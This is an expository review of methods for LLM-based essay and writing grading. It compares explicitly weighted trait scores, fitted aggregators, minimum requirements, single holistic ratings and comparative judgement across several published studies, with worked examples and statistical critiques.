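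Supporters of explicit weights would have the judge score each part and then combine the scores with a formula whose weights anyone can read. A student who disputes a grade can then see which trait lost the most points. A school that decides grammar should count for less can recompute every grade without running the judge again. Another reason, given by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *HD-Eval*, is that a language model asked for a final verdict has its own biases about what matters, and these may differ from the preferences of human experts.

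Someone still has to choose the weights. Gao and colleagues set theirs by hand for each genre. Other researchers weight all the answers equally, have a language model choose weights for each task, or fit weights to human grades.

### One text, three totals

Suppose a judge gives a text 7 for language, 6 for logic, 8 for emotion and 5 for its opening and ending. The table applies three invented sets of weights to these scores.

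| Trait | Score | Equal weights | Fiction weights | Argument weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Logic | 6 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Emotion | 8 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Opening and ending | 5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **6.5** | **7.0** | **6.4** |

The text's best quality is its emotion, which most readers value more in a story than in an argument. With equal weights, the text gets 6.5 whether it is graded as a story or as an argument.

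Equal weights need no human grades and can't be badly fitted, but they aren't neutral. A quality counts for more if the designer splits it into more questions, as happened with evidence in the Main Street example. Weights set by a model can vary with the task and also need no human grades, but nothing ensures that they match what human graders value. Weights fitted to human grades do reflect what the graders value, but they require graded texts and reproduce the graders' tastes and mistakes.

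### Fitting weights to human grades

Researchers worked out several ways to fit weights in 2024, using judges that are now old. The simplest comes from Que, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *HelloBench*, a test of how well models write long texts. They wrote a short checklist for each kind of task, such as story writing or news summaries. Five university students then graded 2,588 texts by four models. For each text, they answered every checklist question on a five-step scale from 0 to 1 and gave an overall score from 0 to 10. Linear regression found the weights $w_i$ that best reproduce the overall score $y$ from the answers $x_i$:

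$$y \approx w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Que and colleagues rescaled the weights for each kind of task so that they add up to 100. After that, the method needs no more human grades. GPT-4o answers the checklist, and the formula turns its answers into a score.

They tested the method on summaries. When GPT-4o rated each summary from 0 to 10, Spearman's rho with the human scores was 0.08. Putting the checklist in the prompt, but still asking for one rating, raised it to 0.15. A plain average of GPT-4o's checklist answers reached 0.26, and the fitted weights reached 0.32, which is still low. The weights therefore helped less than scoring the questions separately did. Even the gain from separate scoring is uncertain, because the reported p-values imply about 700 summaries for the single ratings and only about 230 for the two methods that combined separate answers.

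Some of the fitted weights are odd. For stories, the question of whether the story is flawless has the largest weight (26%), while the question of whether it is engaging and original has 11%. Asking whether a story is flawless is close to asking for a holistic rating, so the regression gave the most weight to the one question that doesn't break the judgement into parts. Some of the fits also use very little data. For explanations, the regression estimated six weights from eight graded texts, because that category had only two instructions.

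HD-Eval needs a different kind of human data, expert scores on broad criteria such as coherence. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 divide these criteria into narrower ones, then divide some of those again, to a maximum of three levels. The experts never saw the narrower criteria. GPT-4 scored each text on every criterion, and a small model, called an aggregator, learned to predict the expert scores from GPT-4's scores. To decide which criteria to divide further, Liu and colleagues shuffled each criterion's scores and measured how much worse the aggregator's predictions became.

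The aggregator learns from the judge's own answers, so it can give little weight to a question that the judge answers badly. The HelloBench weights can't adjust this way, because Que and colleagues fitted them to people's answers and then applied them to GPT-4o's.

Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of short text and used half of each dataset for training. The table gives average Pearson correlations with human scores.

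| Method | News summaries | Dialogue replies | Sentences generated from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the narrower criteria | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Narrower criteria, plain average | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Narrower criteria, fitted neural network | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

For the sentences generated from data, asking sub-questions and averaging the answers did worse than asking for a single rating. The sub-questions helped only when a fitted aggregator combined the answers. For dialogue, fitting the aggregator brought almost no improvement.

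Too little training data can make fitted weights worse than equal ones. Weights fitted by linear regression on a quarter of the dialogue data gave a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.60 for the plain average. With half the data, the regression only matched the average. Liu and colleagues report that 5% of the data was enough for a small neural network. None of these texts was as long as a school essay.

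Both methods look for one set of weights that suits everyone, but human graders differ in what they value and how they use a scale. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2024) therefore predicts the score a particular person would give. It used nine questions about conversations with an IT-help assistant, including one about overall satisfaction. For each question, GPT-3.5 gave a probability for every allowed answer. A small neural network used all these probabilities to predict each grader's answers. The weights in its first layer are $W + W^a$, where $W$ is the same for all graders and $W^a$ is specific to grader $a$. The later layers work the same way.

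This method needs the most detailed human data of the three, because people have to answer every question and the data must record who gave each answer. Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 graders gave to artificial conversations, then tested it on 223 real conversations. Its correlation with human satisfaction scores was 0.35, compared with 0.14 when they used GPT-3.5's answer to the satisfaction question directly. The typical error on the four-point scale fell from 0.90 with the direct answer to 0.42 with the network. Always guessing the average would have given an error of 0.82, which is smaller than the direct answer's.

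Much of this gain came from the personal weights, which fit the network to each grader. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.20, about the same as for a network that had personal weights but only the satisfaction question (0.21). Such weights are useful to a company that wants to predict its customers' satisfaction, but they would be awkward for a school, since a student's grade shouldn't depend on which teacher the network is imitating.

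Hashemi and colleagues also gave the network the human graders' answers to the other eight questions, and the correlation rose to 0.72. The larger problem in this experiment was therefore GPT-3.5's poor answers, which better weights could only partly make up for.

### How Tree-of-Writing works

Feng and colleagues use no human grades and have a language model choose the weights. They built this method, Tree-of-Writing, along with HoWToBench, a set of 1,302 Chinese writing instructions in 12 genres, from fiction and poetry to contracts and official documents. In completion tasks, a model fills a gap in an existing text, in guided tasks it works from an outline, and in open tasks it gets little more than a genre and a one-sentence summary. Each instruction comes with a reference text, usually by a professional writer, which the judge is given along with the text it is grading.

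The tree has three branches. The content branch divides into "leaves", which are traits such as language, logic, emotion, and opening and ending. The format branch has leaves for plot and structure, for paragraphing, and for headings and lists. The impression branch has no leaves and is a single overall rating from 1 to 10, so the method includes a holistic rating.

Each leaf has its own prompt, except headings and lists, which a program checks. For most content leaves, the reference text counts as a 6, and the judge decides how much better or worse the new text is. Paragraphing and headings can score only 0, 5 or 10.

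Before the judge sees any of the texts, a model reads the writing instruction and assigns a weight to each leaf. Write $c_i$ for the content leaf scores, $f_j$ for the format leaf scores and $I$ for the impression score. Then

$$C = \sum_i w_i c_i \qquad F = \sum_j v_j f_j \qquad \text{total} = w_C C + w_F F + w_I I$$

where the $w_i$ add up to 1 and so do the $v_j$. All texts written for one instruction get the same weights, and the judge can't adjust them to favour a text it likes. The choice of weights still rests on a model's opinion, but people can inspect that opinion and overrule it.

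The model does not set $w_C$, $w_F$ and $w_I$. Feng and colleagues say they average the three branches "based on the number of leaf nodes", which probably means that each branch's weight is proportional to its number of leaves. With four content leaves, three format leaves and the impression score, the weights would be 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Suppose the text in the example above has a format score of 6 and an impression score of 8. With the fiction weights its total is 0.5 × 7.0 + 0.375 × 6 + 0.125 × 8 = 6.75, and with the argument weights it is 6.45. The difference of 0.6 in the content score becomes 0.3 in the total because content makes up half of the total.

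The prompt for weights allows negative values in rare cases, on the grounds that emotion, for example, can make an argument less rigorous. These values can distort the totals. A text loses points for doing well on a leaf with a negative weight, and the total can fall outside the scale. For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1, leaf scores of 10, 10, 1 and 10 give 11.8 out of 10.

The logic prompt also sets the reference text at 8 instead of 6. A text exactly as good as its reference would therefore get a content score of 6.4 with the fiction weights above and 7.0 with the argument weights. The difference doesn't affect the ranking of texts written for the same instruction, but it makes comparisons between genres unreliable.

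### How closely the scores matched human grades

To compare GPT-4o, the judge, with human raters, Feng and colleagues chose 221 instructions and collected one text per instruction from each of nine models. They hired 36 annotators with backgrounds in writing to grade the texts from 1 to 5. Two annotators graded each text, and their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

Besides the tree, Feng and colleagues tested a detailed single prompt with a rubric for each genre. The judge scores several traits and then gives an overall score in the same reply, without showing how it combines them, which is the practice they object to. In another variant, called auto-planning, the judge also makes up the criteria and the way to combine them. The table shows Pearson correlations between the models' average scores from the judge and their average scores from the annotators. Ranges run from the worst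 to the best of several repeated runs.

| Method | Completion | Guided | Open | All tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, weights set by a model | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 | $7.34 |
| Tree, plain average | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.89 | $7.02 |
| Detailed single prompt | 0.84–0.86 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.89 | $1.31 |
| Auto-planning | 0.63–0.73 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.87–0.88 | $0.89 |

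The weights raised the overall correlation from 0.89 to 0.93 and added only 32 cents to the cost. Kendall's tau rose more, from 0.61 to 0.83. If there were no ties, the weighted tree ordered 33 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine models the same way the annotators did, and the plain average ordered 29 the same way.

Most of the improvement was on guided tasks. On open writing, the weights did not change the Pearson correlation, and the detailed single prompt matched or slightly outperformed the tree at less than a fifth of the cost. The impression score alone reached a Pearson correlation of 0.90 on open writing, although it trailed the full tree on tau (0.72 against 0.78). Of the three tasks, open writing is the closest to grading essays on a set topic, and its results offer the least support for the tree.

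Across all tasks combined, the extra money spent on the tree did bring some improvement. Running the single prompt five times and combining the results cost $6.53, nearly as much as the tree, but the correlation stayed at 0.89.

Feng and colleagues conclude that all three branches contribute, but they report results only for removing content and removing format, not for removing impression. On open writing, removing format left the Pearson correlation at 0.89 and lowered tau from 0.78 to 0.72.

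These are all system-level correlations, which can be high even when a judge grades single texts badly. When Feng and colleagues compared judge models on individual texts, GPT-4o's scores correlated very poorly with human ones. The tree's advantage also varied with the judge. On a separate sample of 300 items, a DeepSeek model reached 0.75 with the tree and 0.59 with the detailed prompt, while Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.72 with both. In a small English trial with 17 instructions, the tree scored 0.85 and the detailed prompt 0.81.

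### Stability and deliberate damage

If silent combination is inconsistent, the relation between the parts and the total should change when the same judge regrades the same text. Feng and colleagues ran auto-planning five times and divided each trait score by the total. Compared with the first run, these ratios changed by 0.273 in all over the four later runs, or about 0.07 per run. The weights in the tree changed by 0.080, or 0.02 per run, so a weight of 0.30 might be 0.28 or 0.32 in another run.

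The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto-planning. Its ratios change whenever the judge changes a trait score, even if the judge combines the scores in the same way, while the tree's figure covers only the weights. The result shows that model-set weights are fairly repeatable, but not how much of auto-planning's instability comes from how the judge combines scores.

In another test, Feng and colleagues damaged 50 texts in ways that should lower their scores. They deleted up to three paragraphs or sentences, repeated up to three paragraphs, or rewrote the text in the wrong genre. The table shows the average change in score.

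| Damage | Full tree | Impression score alone | Auto-planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages deleted | −0.36 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| Passages repeated | −0.49 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Turned into a comment | −0.30 | −0.14 | +0.08 |
| Turned into a letter | −0.31 | −0.36 | +0.04 |
| Turned into an official document | −0.97 | −1.52 | +0.20 |
| Turned into a poem | −0.62 | −0.70 | +0.82 |

Auto-planning gave higher scores to texts in the wrong genre. The tree's score fell every time, but so did the impression score, which is a single rating with no weights, so explicit weights can't be the whole reason for the tree's success. Feng and colleagues did not run this test on the detailed single prompt, the tree's closest competitor.

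There is also reason for some caution about the sizes of the drops. Before the damage, the average total was 5.41, which is lower than the averages for content (5.82), format (5.77) and impression (6.76). A simple weighted average of the three branches could not be lower than all of them.

### When the weights hardly matter

Weights change the order of texts only if the texts have different strengths. If a text that is good on one trait is usually good on the others, almost any set of weights gives a similar ranking.

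How similar can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose that all traits have the same spread and that every pair of traits has the same correlation $r$. Take two sets of weights, $w$ and $v$, that each add up to 1. The correlation between the two totals is

$$\frac{r + (1-r)\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sqrt{\left(r + (1-r)\sum_i w_i^2\right)\left(r + (1-r)\sum_i v_i^2\right)}}$$

As $r$ approaches 1, so does the whole expression, whatever the weights. The table uses the weights from the example.

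| Correlation between traits | Fiction and argument weights | Fiction and equal weights | Argument and equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If traits correlate at 0.8, a grader could mistakenly apply the argument weights to fiction and the ranking would hardly change. Even at 0.5, equal weights give nearly the same ranking as either of the other sets. A modest gain over the plain average, like the one in HoWToBench, is therefore about what one should expect.

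The HelloBench results are consistent with this. On summaries from seven models, the fitted weights and the plain average gave slightly different scores but the same ranking. For imitative writing, where a model writes a new story in the style of a given one, the regression gave all five weights values between 19% and 22%, close to the 20% each would have in a plain average.

Correlated questions also make fitted weights hard to interpret. If two questions nearly always get the same answer, a regression can shift weight from one to the other without predicting any worse, so chance variation in the data decides which gets more. The regression may also give one of them a negative weight. Que and colleagues set a minimum for every weight to prevent this. In the category for writing questions, two of the six weights are 5.26%, apparently because they hit that minimum. One of them is the weight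 for whether the text is easy to understand. The graders may still have cared about clarity, since other questions may already have captured it.

A halo effect in the judge can also make trait scores correlate highly even when the traits differ, and no choice of weights will then recover the lost information. Hashemi and colleagues asked each question in a separate prompt to keep one answer from affecting the next. Que and colleagues put the whole checklist in one prompt to save money.

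The formula describes a collection of texts, and a single student may not fit the pattern. A second-language writer with strong ideas and weak grammar can gain or lose a lot from the weights, even if ideas and grammar go together in most essays. The scores themselves matter as well as their order. In the example, the totals of 7.0 and 6.4 fall on different sides of a pass mark of 6.5.

A trait's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence on the total. In Tree-of-Writing, a paragraphing score can jump from 5 to 10, while a language score might move from 6 to 7. If both traits have the same weight, that change in paragraphing moves the total five times as far. A designer who wants the weights to match each trait's influence should first rescale the scores so that they have a similar spread.

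### Minimum requirements

Any weighted sum with positive weights lets a strength in one trait make up for a weakness in another. This suits many qualities of writing. For example, few readers would want to fail a story for its plain vocabulary if the plot is good.

A weighted average works badly when one fault makes a text useless. A report might get 9 on every trait except accuracy, where it gets 1 because the writer invented the figures. If accuracy has a weight of 0.2, the total is 7.4, well above a pass mark of 5. Accuracy would need more than half of the weight to bring the total below 5, but then small differences in accuracy would also dominate the ranking of honest reports, where they may matter less than clarity or depth.

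Minimum requirements avoid this. The grader first checks whether a text meets a few basic conditions and caps its score if it doesn't. Weights apply only to texts that pass.

The human annotators in HoWToBench worked this way. In their guide for completion tasks, 3 out of 5 is a pass. A factual error, a clash with the surrounding text or pointless repetition puts the score below 3, however good the rest is. A severe safety problem or a failure to fill the gap as instructed means a score of 1. Texts without such faults get a 3, 4 or 5, depending on how they compare with the reference. Tree-of-Writing has no equivalent rule. A well-written passage that contradicts the rest of the story could get a 2 from the annotators and still do well under the formula.

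The checklists in HelloBench are strictly worded, but a response can fail a question and still score well. For news summaries, the judge should count a summary as inaccurate if it finds even the slightest inconsistency with the original article. That question has a weight of 18%, so a summary with a serious error can lose 18 points out of 100 and keep most of the rest, unless the judge also marks it down on other questions.

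Minimum requirements make the grade depend heavily on single answers. A wrong answer from the judge that would move a weighted sum only a little can fail the essay outright when it concerns a minimum requirement. If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good essay on each requirement, and its errors are independent, about 23% of good essays will fail at least one of five requirements. Minimum requirements are safest when they are few and easy to check, such as whether the text answers the assigned question or whether its sources exist, and a teacher should look at any essay that fails one.

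## The case for a single rating

A single overall rating needs no list of questions, no weights and no formula for combining the answers, and it takes only one short call to a model. Its supporters also argue that the quality of a text depends on how its parts work together, which separate questions miss, and that every extra judgement is another chance for a mistake.

### How the parts work together

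If the narrator of a comic story repeats the same flat sentence after every disaster, a sub-question about sentence variety would lower the story's score, even though the repetition may be what makes it funny. The designer could add a question about deliberate repetition, but nobody can list every such effect in advance.

Wiseman made this argument about school essays in 1949. Sadler extended it to universities in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009). Lecturers break their judgements into criteria to make grading more open and objective, but Sadler argued that such schemes don't capture the full complexity of judging many qualities at once and can distort grades. The alternative is to judge the whole piece first and explain the judgement afterwards.

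Many human graders already seem to judge a piece of writing as a whole. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) had twelve lecturers think aloud while they graded two written assignments. The lecturers judged holistically, and many ignored the written criteria. The others mostly used the criteria afterwards to refine, check or justify a grade. If a human reference score comes from an overall impression, a weighted sum of traits is an indirect way to predict it.

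However, the way people grade isn't necessarily the way they should. The readers in the 1961 study by Diederich, French and Carlton also relied on their own impressions and disagreed widely. Sub-questions can also address the whole text. In EssayBench, for example, the judge checks whether a conclusion returns to the claims in the introduction.

### Extra judgements and extra errors

More judgements don't always mean more error. Suppose a judge answers $k$ questions about a text, the random error in each answer has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of these errors have correlation $\rho$. The error in the plain average of the answers then has variance

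$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the errors are independent, averaging the answers to 25 questions reduces the typical error to a fifth of a single answer's. But one model's answers about one text probably share many of their errors. If the correlation between errors is $\rho = 0.5$, the typical error never falls below 71% of a single answer's, however many questions are asked. If a judge's direct overall rating has a smaller typical error than that, the direct rating is the better choice. Averaging also can't remove a shared bias, so if every answer is half a point too low, the average will be half a point too low as well.

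The case for a single rating is stronger if a judge's views on different traits all come from one general impression. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for signs of this inside 25 small open-weight models that graded English tests taken by Taiwanese college students. They had another model damage good responses on one trait at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary, and recorded how the graders' internal activations changed. They used the average change for each trait as that trait's "direction", then added these directions to a model's activations while it graded a damaged response.

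Adding the grammar direction to a response with damaged grammar raised the overall score, but adding the direction for a different trait raised it almost as much. On average, the matching direction raised the score by 0.007 points more, about 2% of its effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that the traits share one control.

The small advantage is weak evidence for that conclusion. A judge that added up independent trait scores would show the same pattern, because better vocabulary would raise its total by the same amount whether or not the grammar was damaged. The directions stopped raising the score once Huang and colleagues removed the component common to all of them, which is stronger evidence of a shared control.

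The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the median correlation between their scores and human scores was 0.41. They also gave only overall scores, so the experiment doesn't show how independent a judge's scores for separate traits would be.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

The American research organisation RAND tested the single rating directly against more elaborate designs. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

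- Single rubric: the judge receives the human graders' rubric and returns one score in one call.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, with an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
- List of items: the judge decides separately whether each required item is present, and a program adds up the yes answers.
- Criteria decomposition: a model turns the rubric into a tree of narrower questions, and a weighted formula combines the scores.
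- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy tries variations of the prompt and looks for the one with the smallest error on practice texts.

The researchers tested every method except the list of items on 235 argumentative essays from PERSUADE, a collection of writing by American students in grades 6 to 12. Two or three experts had graded each essay from 1 to 6 with a holistic rubric. This gave the single-rubric judge an advantage, because it produced the same kind of score.

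Criteria decomposition took the most preparation. OpenAI's o4-mini divided the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, each with its own six-level scale. To set the weights, Dev and colleagues used artificial essays instead of human-graded ones. GPT-4.1 wrote each essay to deserve a particular score, and o4-mini graded it. A program kept the essay only if the two scores matched and the text wasn't too similar to others, and a person then checked the scores. The researchers used 85 such essays to search for the weights with the smallest error. Their search algorithm, differential evolution, repeatedly combines and varies candidate sets of weights and keeps the better ones.

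The table gives the mean absolute error on the student essays as a share of the scale. If the scale from 1 to 6 counts as five points long, an error of 0.13 is about two-thirds of a point.

| Judge | Single rubric | Rewritten rubric | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.180 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.142 |
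| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 |

Decomposition had a larger error than the single rubric with every judge. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, the error was larger by about four percentage points, or 0.2 points on the essay scale, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The difference was 1.4 percentage points with GPT-4.1 mini and close to zero with GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 models were the newest of the five, so the disadvantage may shrink as judges improve, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

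The study's headline result, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error credited to the single rubric, measures the benefit of a better model, not a simpler method. It compares the single-rubric judges with weaker baseline models that also used the single rubric. The figure comes from two tests, one on AI agents that order DNA and one on how models respond to harmful requests, and neither involved essays or decomposition.

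### Problems with RAND's tree

The printed tree has four questions, although the main text describes six. The fitted weights are 49% for structure and coherence, 28% for critical thinking, 15% for evidence and 8% for language.

The evidence question doesn't fit the assignment. Its descriptions refer to evidence "from source texts" at all six levels. But according to RAND's instructions to its human graders, these assignments don't call for outside sources, and the original rubric doesn't mention them. A student who argued well from personal experience could therefore lose marks. Dev and colleagues had a person review the tree, and the reviewer changed nothing.

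The weights may also overfit the artificial essays, as Dev and colleagues suspect. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, trees of this size generated by o4-mini had an error of about 0.09 on the artificial essays and 0.142 on the students' essays, though real essays may be harder to grade by any method. Dev and colleagues did not try equal weights or weights fitted to human grades, so their experiment tests one rather weak form of decomposition.

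The rewritten rubric is in some ways a better test of splitting the judgement, because it is also analytic. The judge rates position, evidence, organisation, language and grammar, then reaches an overall score using rules that set minimum ratings rather than weights. A 5, for example, requires at least 5 on the first three traits and at least 4 on the other two. For four of the five judges, the error was within 0.006 of the single rubric's, even though an essay rated 3 on every trait doesn't qualify for any score under the rules. On these essays, rating traits before the overall score made little difference, which favours the single rubric only for its simplicity.

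Prompt optimisation did badly with four of the five judges, whose errors ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. The printed prompt uses a scale from 1 to 4, but experts graded the essays from 1 to 6, and this mismatch probably explains much of the failure.

The best result for separate questions came from a test with 48 answers to biology questions, each with its own list of up to 22 required items. Judging one item at a time reduced the error for the three smaller judges, most for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 0.263 to 0.155), and slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain these differences. A factual report might have such a list, but a story or an opinion essay usually doesn't.

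In RAND's test, GPT-4.1 used the single rubric to grade 47 essays in ten seconds for 19 cents. Three administrative assistants, who each graded a different set of 47 essays, took about five hours and cost $300 apiece, and they made larger errors. A method that cost 25 times as much as GPT-4.1 with the single rubric would still come to only ten cents an essay, so the saving from using a single rubric matters to a developer who grades millions of texts but hardly to a teacher who grades thirty.

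Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, because they were slower and more expensive and many don't let users minimise the randomness of their replies. This gap is important because the leading models now reason. A reasoning judge may consider evidence, structure and language without being asked to before it gives a single score. If so, the two designs differ less in practice than their prompts do.

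### Overall scores and trait scores

Kucia and colleagues provide the other main evidence for the single rating, from much larger collections of essays. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 persuasive essays by American students, each with one overall score. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by English learners with scores on six traits, and DREsS has 8,487 essays by English learners with scores on three. The judges were three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025.

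The table shows quadratic weighted kappa. The number before each arrow is for a short prompt that gave only the scale and any trait names, and the number after it is for the full rubric.

| Judge | ASAP 2.0, overall score | ELLIPSE, six traits | DREsS, three traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.32 → 0.24 | 0.41 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
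| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.27 → 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.12 → 0.30 | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.10 |

All five judges agreed best with humans on the overall score. The full rubric improved every judge's agreement on that score, but the short prompt did better on traits in seven of ten cases. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. Larger and newer judges were not always better. Llama's 70B version beat the 405B version under most conditions, and the GPT-OSS models, the newest of the five, did worst, with scores as much as 1.5 points too low on average.

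The main objection is that the comparison doesn't isolate the form of the score. The overall scores and the trait scores come from different collections of essays, written by different students and graded by different people. Human raters may also agree less with one another about phraseology than about overall quality, which would limit how closely any judge could match their scores.

Kucia and colleagues also did not combine the trait scores into a total and compare it with a holistic grade. A judge could be mediocre on each of six traits and still produce a good average if its errors partly cancel. The study's results show that judges are worse at reproducing human trait scores, which matters for feedback, but they don't show that a single rating is the best way to get an overall grade.

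### How much of the gap is severity

With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's kappa for cohesion in the ELLIPSE essays was 0.57, close to its result for overall scores. For grammar, its kappa was only 0.20, and its scores averaged 1.04 points below the human scores on a five-point scale. Kucia and colleagues think the model grades mainly on formal correctness, while human raters are more lenient if the meaning is clear. They also didn't say in their prompts that the writers were learning English, so the model may have held them to the standard of native speakers.

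Kappa falls when two sets of scores have different averages, so some of the low agreement comes from this constant harshness, which is easy to correct. For grammar, the standard deviation was 0.69 for the human scores and 0.54 for the judge's. By the formula from de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, adding 1.04 to each of the judge's scores would change kappa to about

$$0.203 \times \frac{0.69^2 + 0.54^2 + 1.04^2}{0.69^2 + 0.54^2} \approx 0.49$$

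Applying the same correction to all six traits raises their average kappa from 0.32 to about 0.50. The best result for overall scores stays at 0.60 because that judge had almost no bias to correct. The correction therefore closes roughly two-thirds of the gap between overall scores and ELLIPSE traits. These figures are approximate because the published numbers are rounded averages over two parts of each collection.

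The formula also gives the Pearson correlations implied by the published figures. For the ELLIPSE traits they average 0.51 with the short prompt and 0.50 with the full rubric, and for overall scores they are 0.62 and 0.61. The full rubric therefore changed how harshly this judge scored and how widely its scores varied, but hardly changed their correlation with human scores. If long trait descriptions had confused the judge, the correlations should have fallen too.

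Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating a judge's bias from a small set of human-graded essays and subtracting it from later scores. To find out how many essays this takes, they tried larger and larger samples until the 95% confidence interval for the average bias no longer included zero. On ELLIPSE, the median number needed was five essays, the smallest sample they tried.

Five essays are enough to detect a large bias but not to measure it well. Judging from the published figures, the judge's errors on grammar had a standard deviation of about 0.63. An estimate from five essays could easily be off by half a point, while with 50 essays the margin of error would be about 0.17. For Llama 3.1 70B's overall scores with the full rubric, it took 515 essays to detect the bias in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other, but a bias of 0.05 points is too small to need correcting.

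### How much detail the rubric needs

A single rating is simplest when the rubric is also short. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested how much detail in the rubric helps, using language models from 2024 and earlier as judges. They used eight collections of short texts, including summaries, conversations and stories, with human scores on 34 criteria. The judge received a general instruction to rate quality, the name of one criterion, or the name with a full description of each score.

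For GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest judge, the average Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.414 with the general instruction, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full description. A word like "coherence" apparently needed little explanation. The full description did help with stories, where it raised the correlation, averaged over the judges, from 0.262 to 0.318 on one collection and from 0.273 to 0.340 on the other. This fits the argument for genre-specific criteria, because qualities such as surprise and empathy are harder to judge from their names alone.

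Murugadoss and colleagues also scored the texts by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. On both story collections, perplexity matched human scores at least as well as ratings from the general instruction did (0.237 against 0.232, and 0.275 against 0.193). If a designer asks a model to rate "quality" with no further guidance, the ratings may reflect little more than how predictable the prose is.

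Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, ran a similar test on 12,100 essays by learners of English. Four models rated each essay from 0 to 5 with the original 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or only the scale. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, the full rubric beat the summary by less than 0.01 in kappa, and GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference between the two. All three did worse without a rubric. But Gemini 1.5 Flash scored more generously and agreed less with the experts as it received more detail.

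The short rubric made the prompts about a quarter longer than they were with no rubric, while the full one doubled their length. The saving from the short rubric is small for a single class, but teachers may care more about the effort of writing a long one. Yoshida also notes that kappa was only around 0.6, while experts typically reach 0.8 to 0.9 with one another.

The comparison may understate how much a detailed rubric can help. The expert grades were only low, medium or high, so Yoshida converted the judges' scores to the same three levels, with 4 and 5 both counting as high. If a full rubric helped a judge tell a 4 from a 5, this measure would not show the improvement. Yoshida also did not test any reasoning models.

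### Choosing the better of two essays

Comparative judgement is pairwise comparison without a rubric, in which a statistical model turns many choices between two essays into a scale. In the usual model, each essay has a quality $q$, and the probability that a judge prefers essay $i$ to essay $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_i - q_j)}}$$

Two equally good essays each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. An essay that is one unit better has a 73% chance, and one that is two units better has an 88% chance. A program finds the quality scores $q$ that best fit all the choices.

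The method avoids the severity problem. A judge that thinks every essay is a point worse than a teacher would can still make the same choices as the teacher. If a school needs grades and not just an order, it can include essays that stand at the grade boundaries, as the English exam board AQA explains in *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*

No More Marking sells schools comparative judgement, in which judges choose the better of two essays, and it now has language models make most of those choices. *The black box of AI assessment*, published in April 2026 by its director of education, Christodoulou, and its chief executive, Wheadon, reports how often judges agree on children's creative writing. Two people choose the same essay about 85% of the time, and a model and a person do so 82% to 83% of the time. In one study, the organisation also assigned some schools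 to human judges and others to AI judges, and pupils' results correlated about as strongly from one assessment to the next in both groups.

Models make 90% of the comparisons and teachers the other 10%, so that teachers still see each piece of writing twice. This implies about twenty comparisons per piece. A thousand essays would need roughly 10,000 comparisons, about 2% of all possible pairs.

These figures come from the product's seller, in an article that ends by inviting readers to try it. Christodoulou and Wheadon don't name the model, give the number of essays, or explain how they chose the pairs. The choice of pairs matters because almost any judge can tell a strong essay from a very weak one, while the judges that Ying and colleagues tested on harder pairs did little better than guessing. The human figure of 85% is a useful comparison if it comes from equally difficult pairs.

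Christodoulou reads the essays on which people and the model disagree most, and finds that the cause is usually human error, because someone pressed the wrong button or struggled to read bad handwriting. Christodoulou has also found no systematic way to trick the AI judges. But irrelevant features often swayed the pairwise judges that Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested, so schools should check for this problem before they rely on the method.

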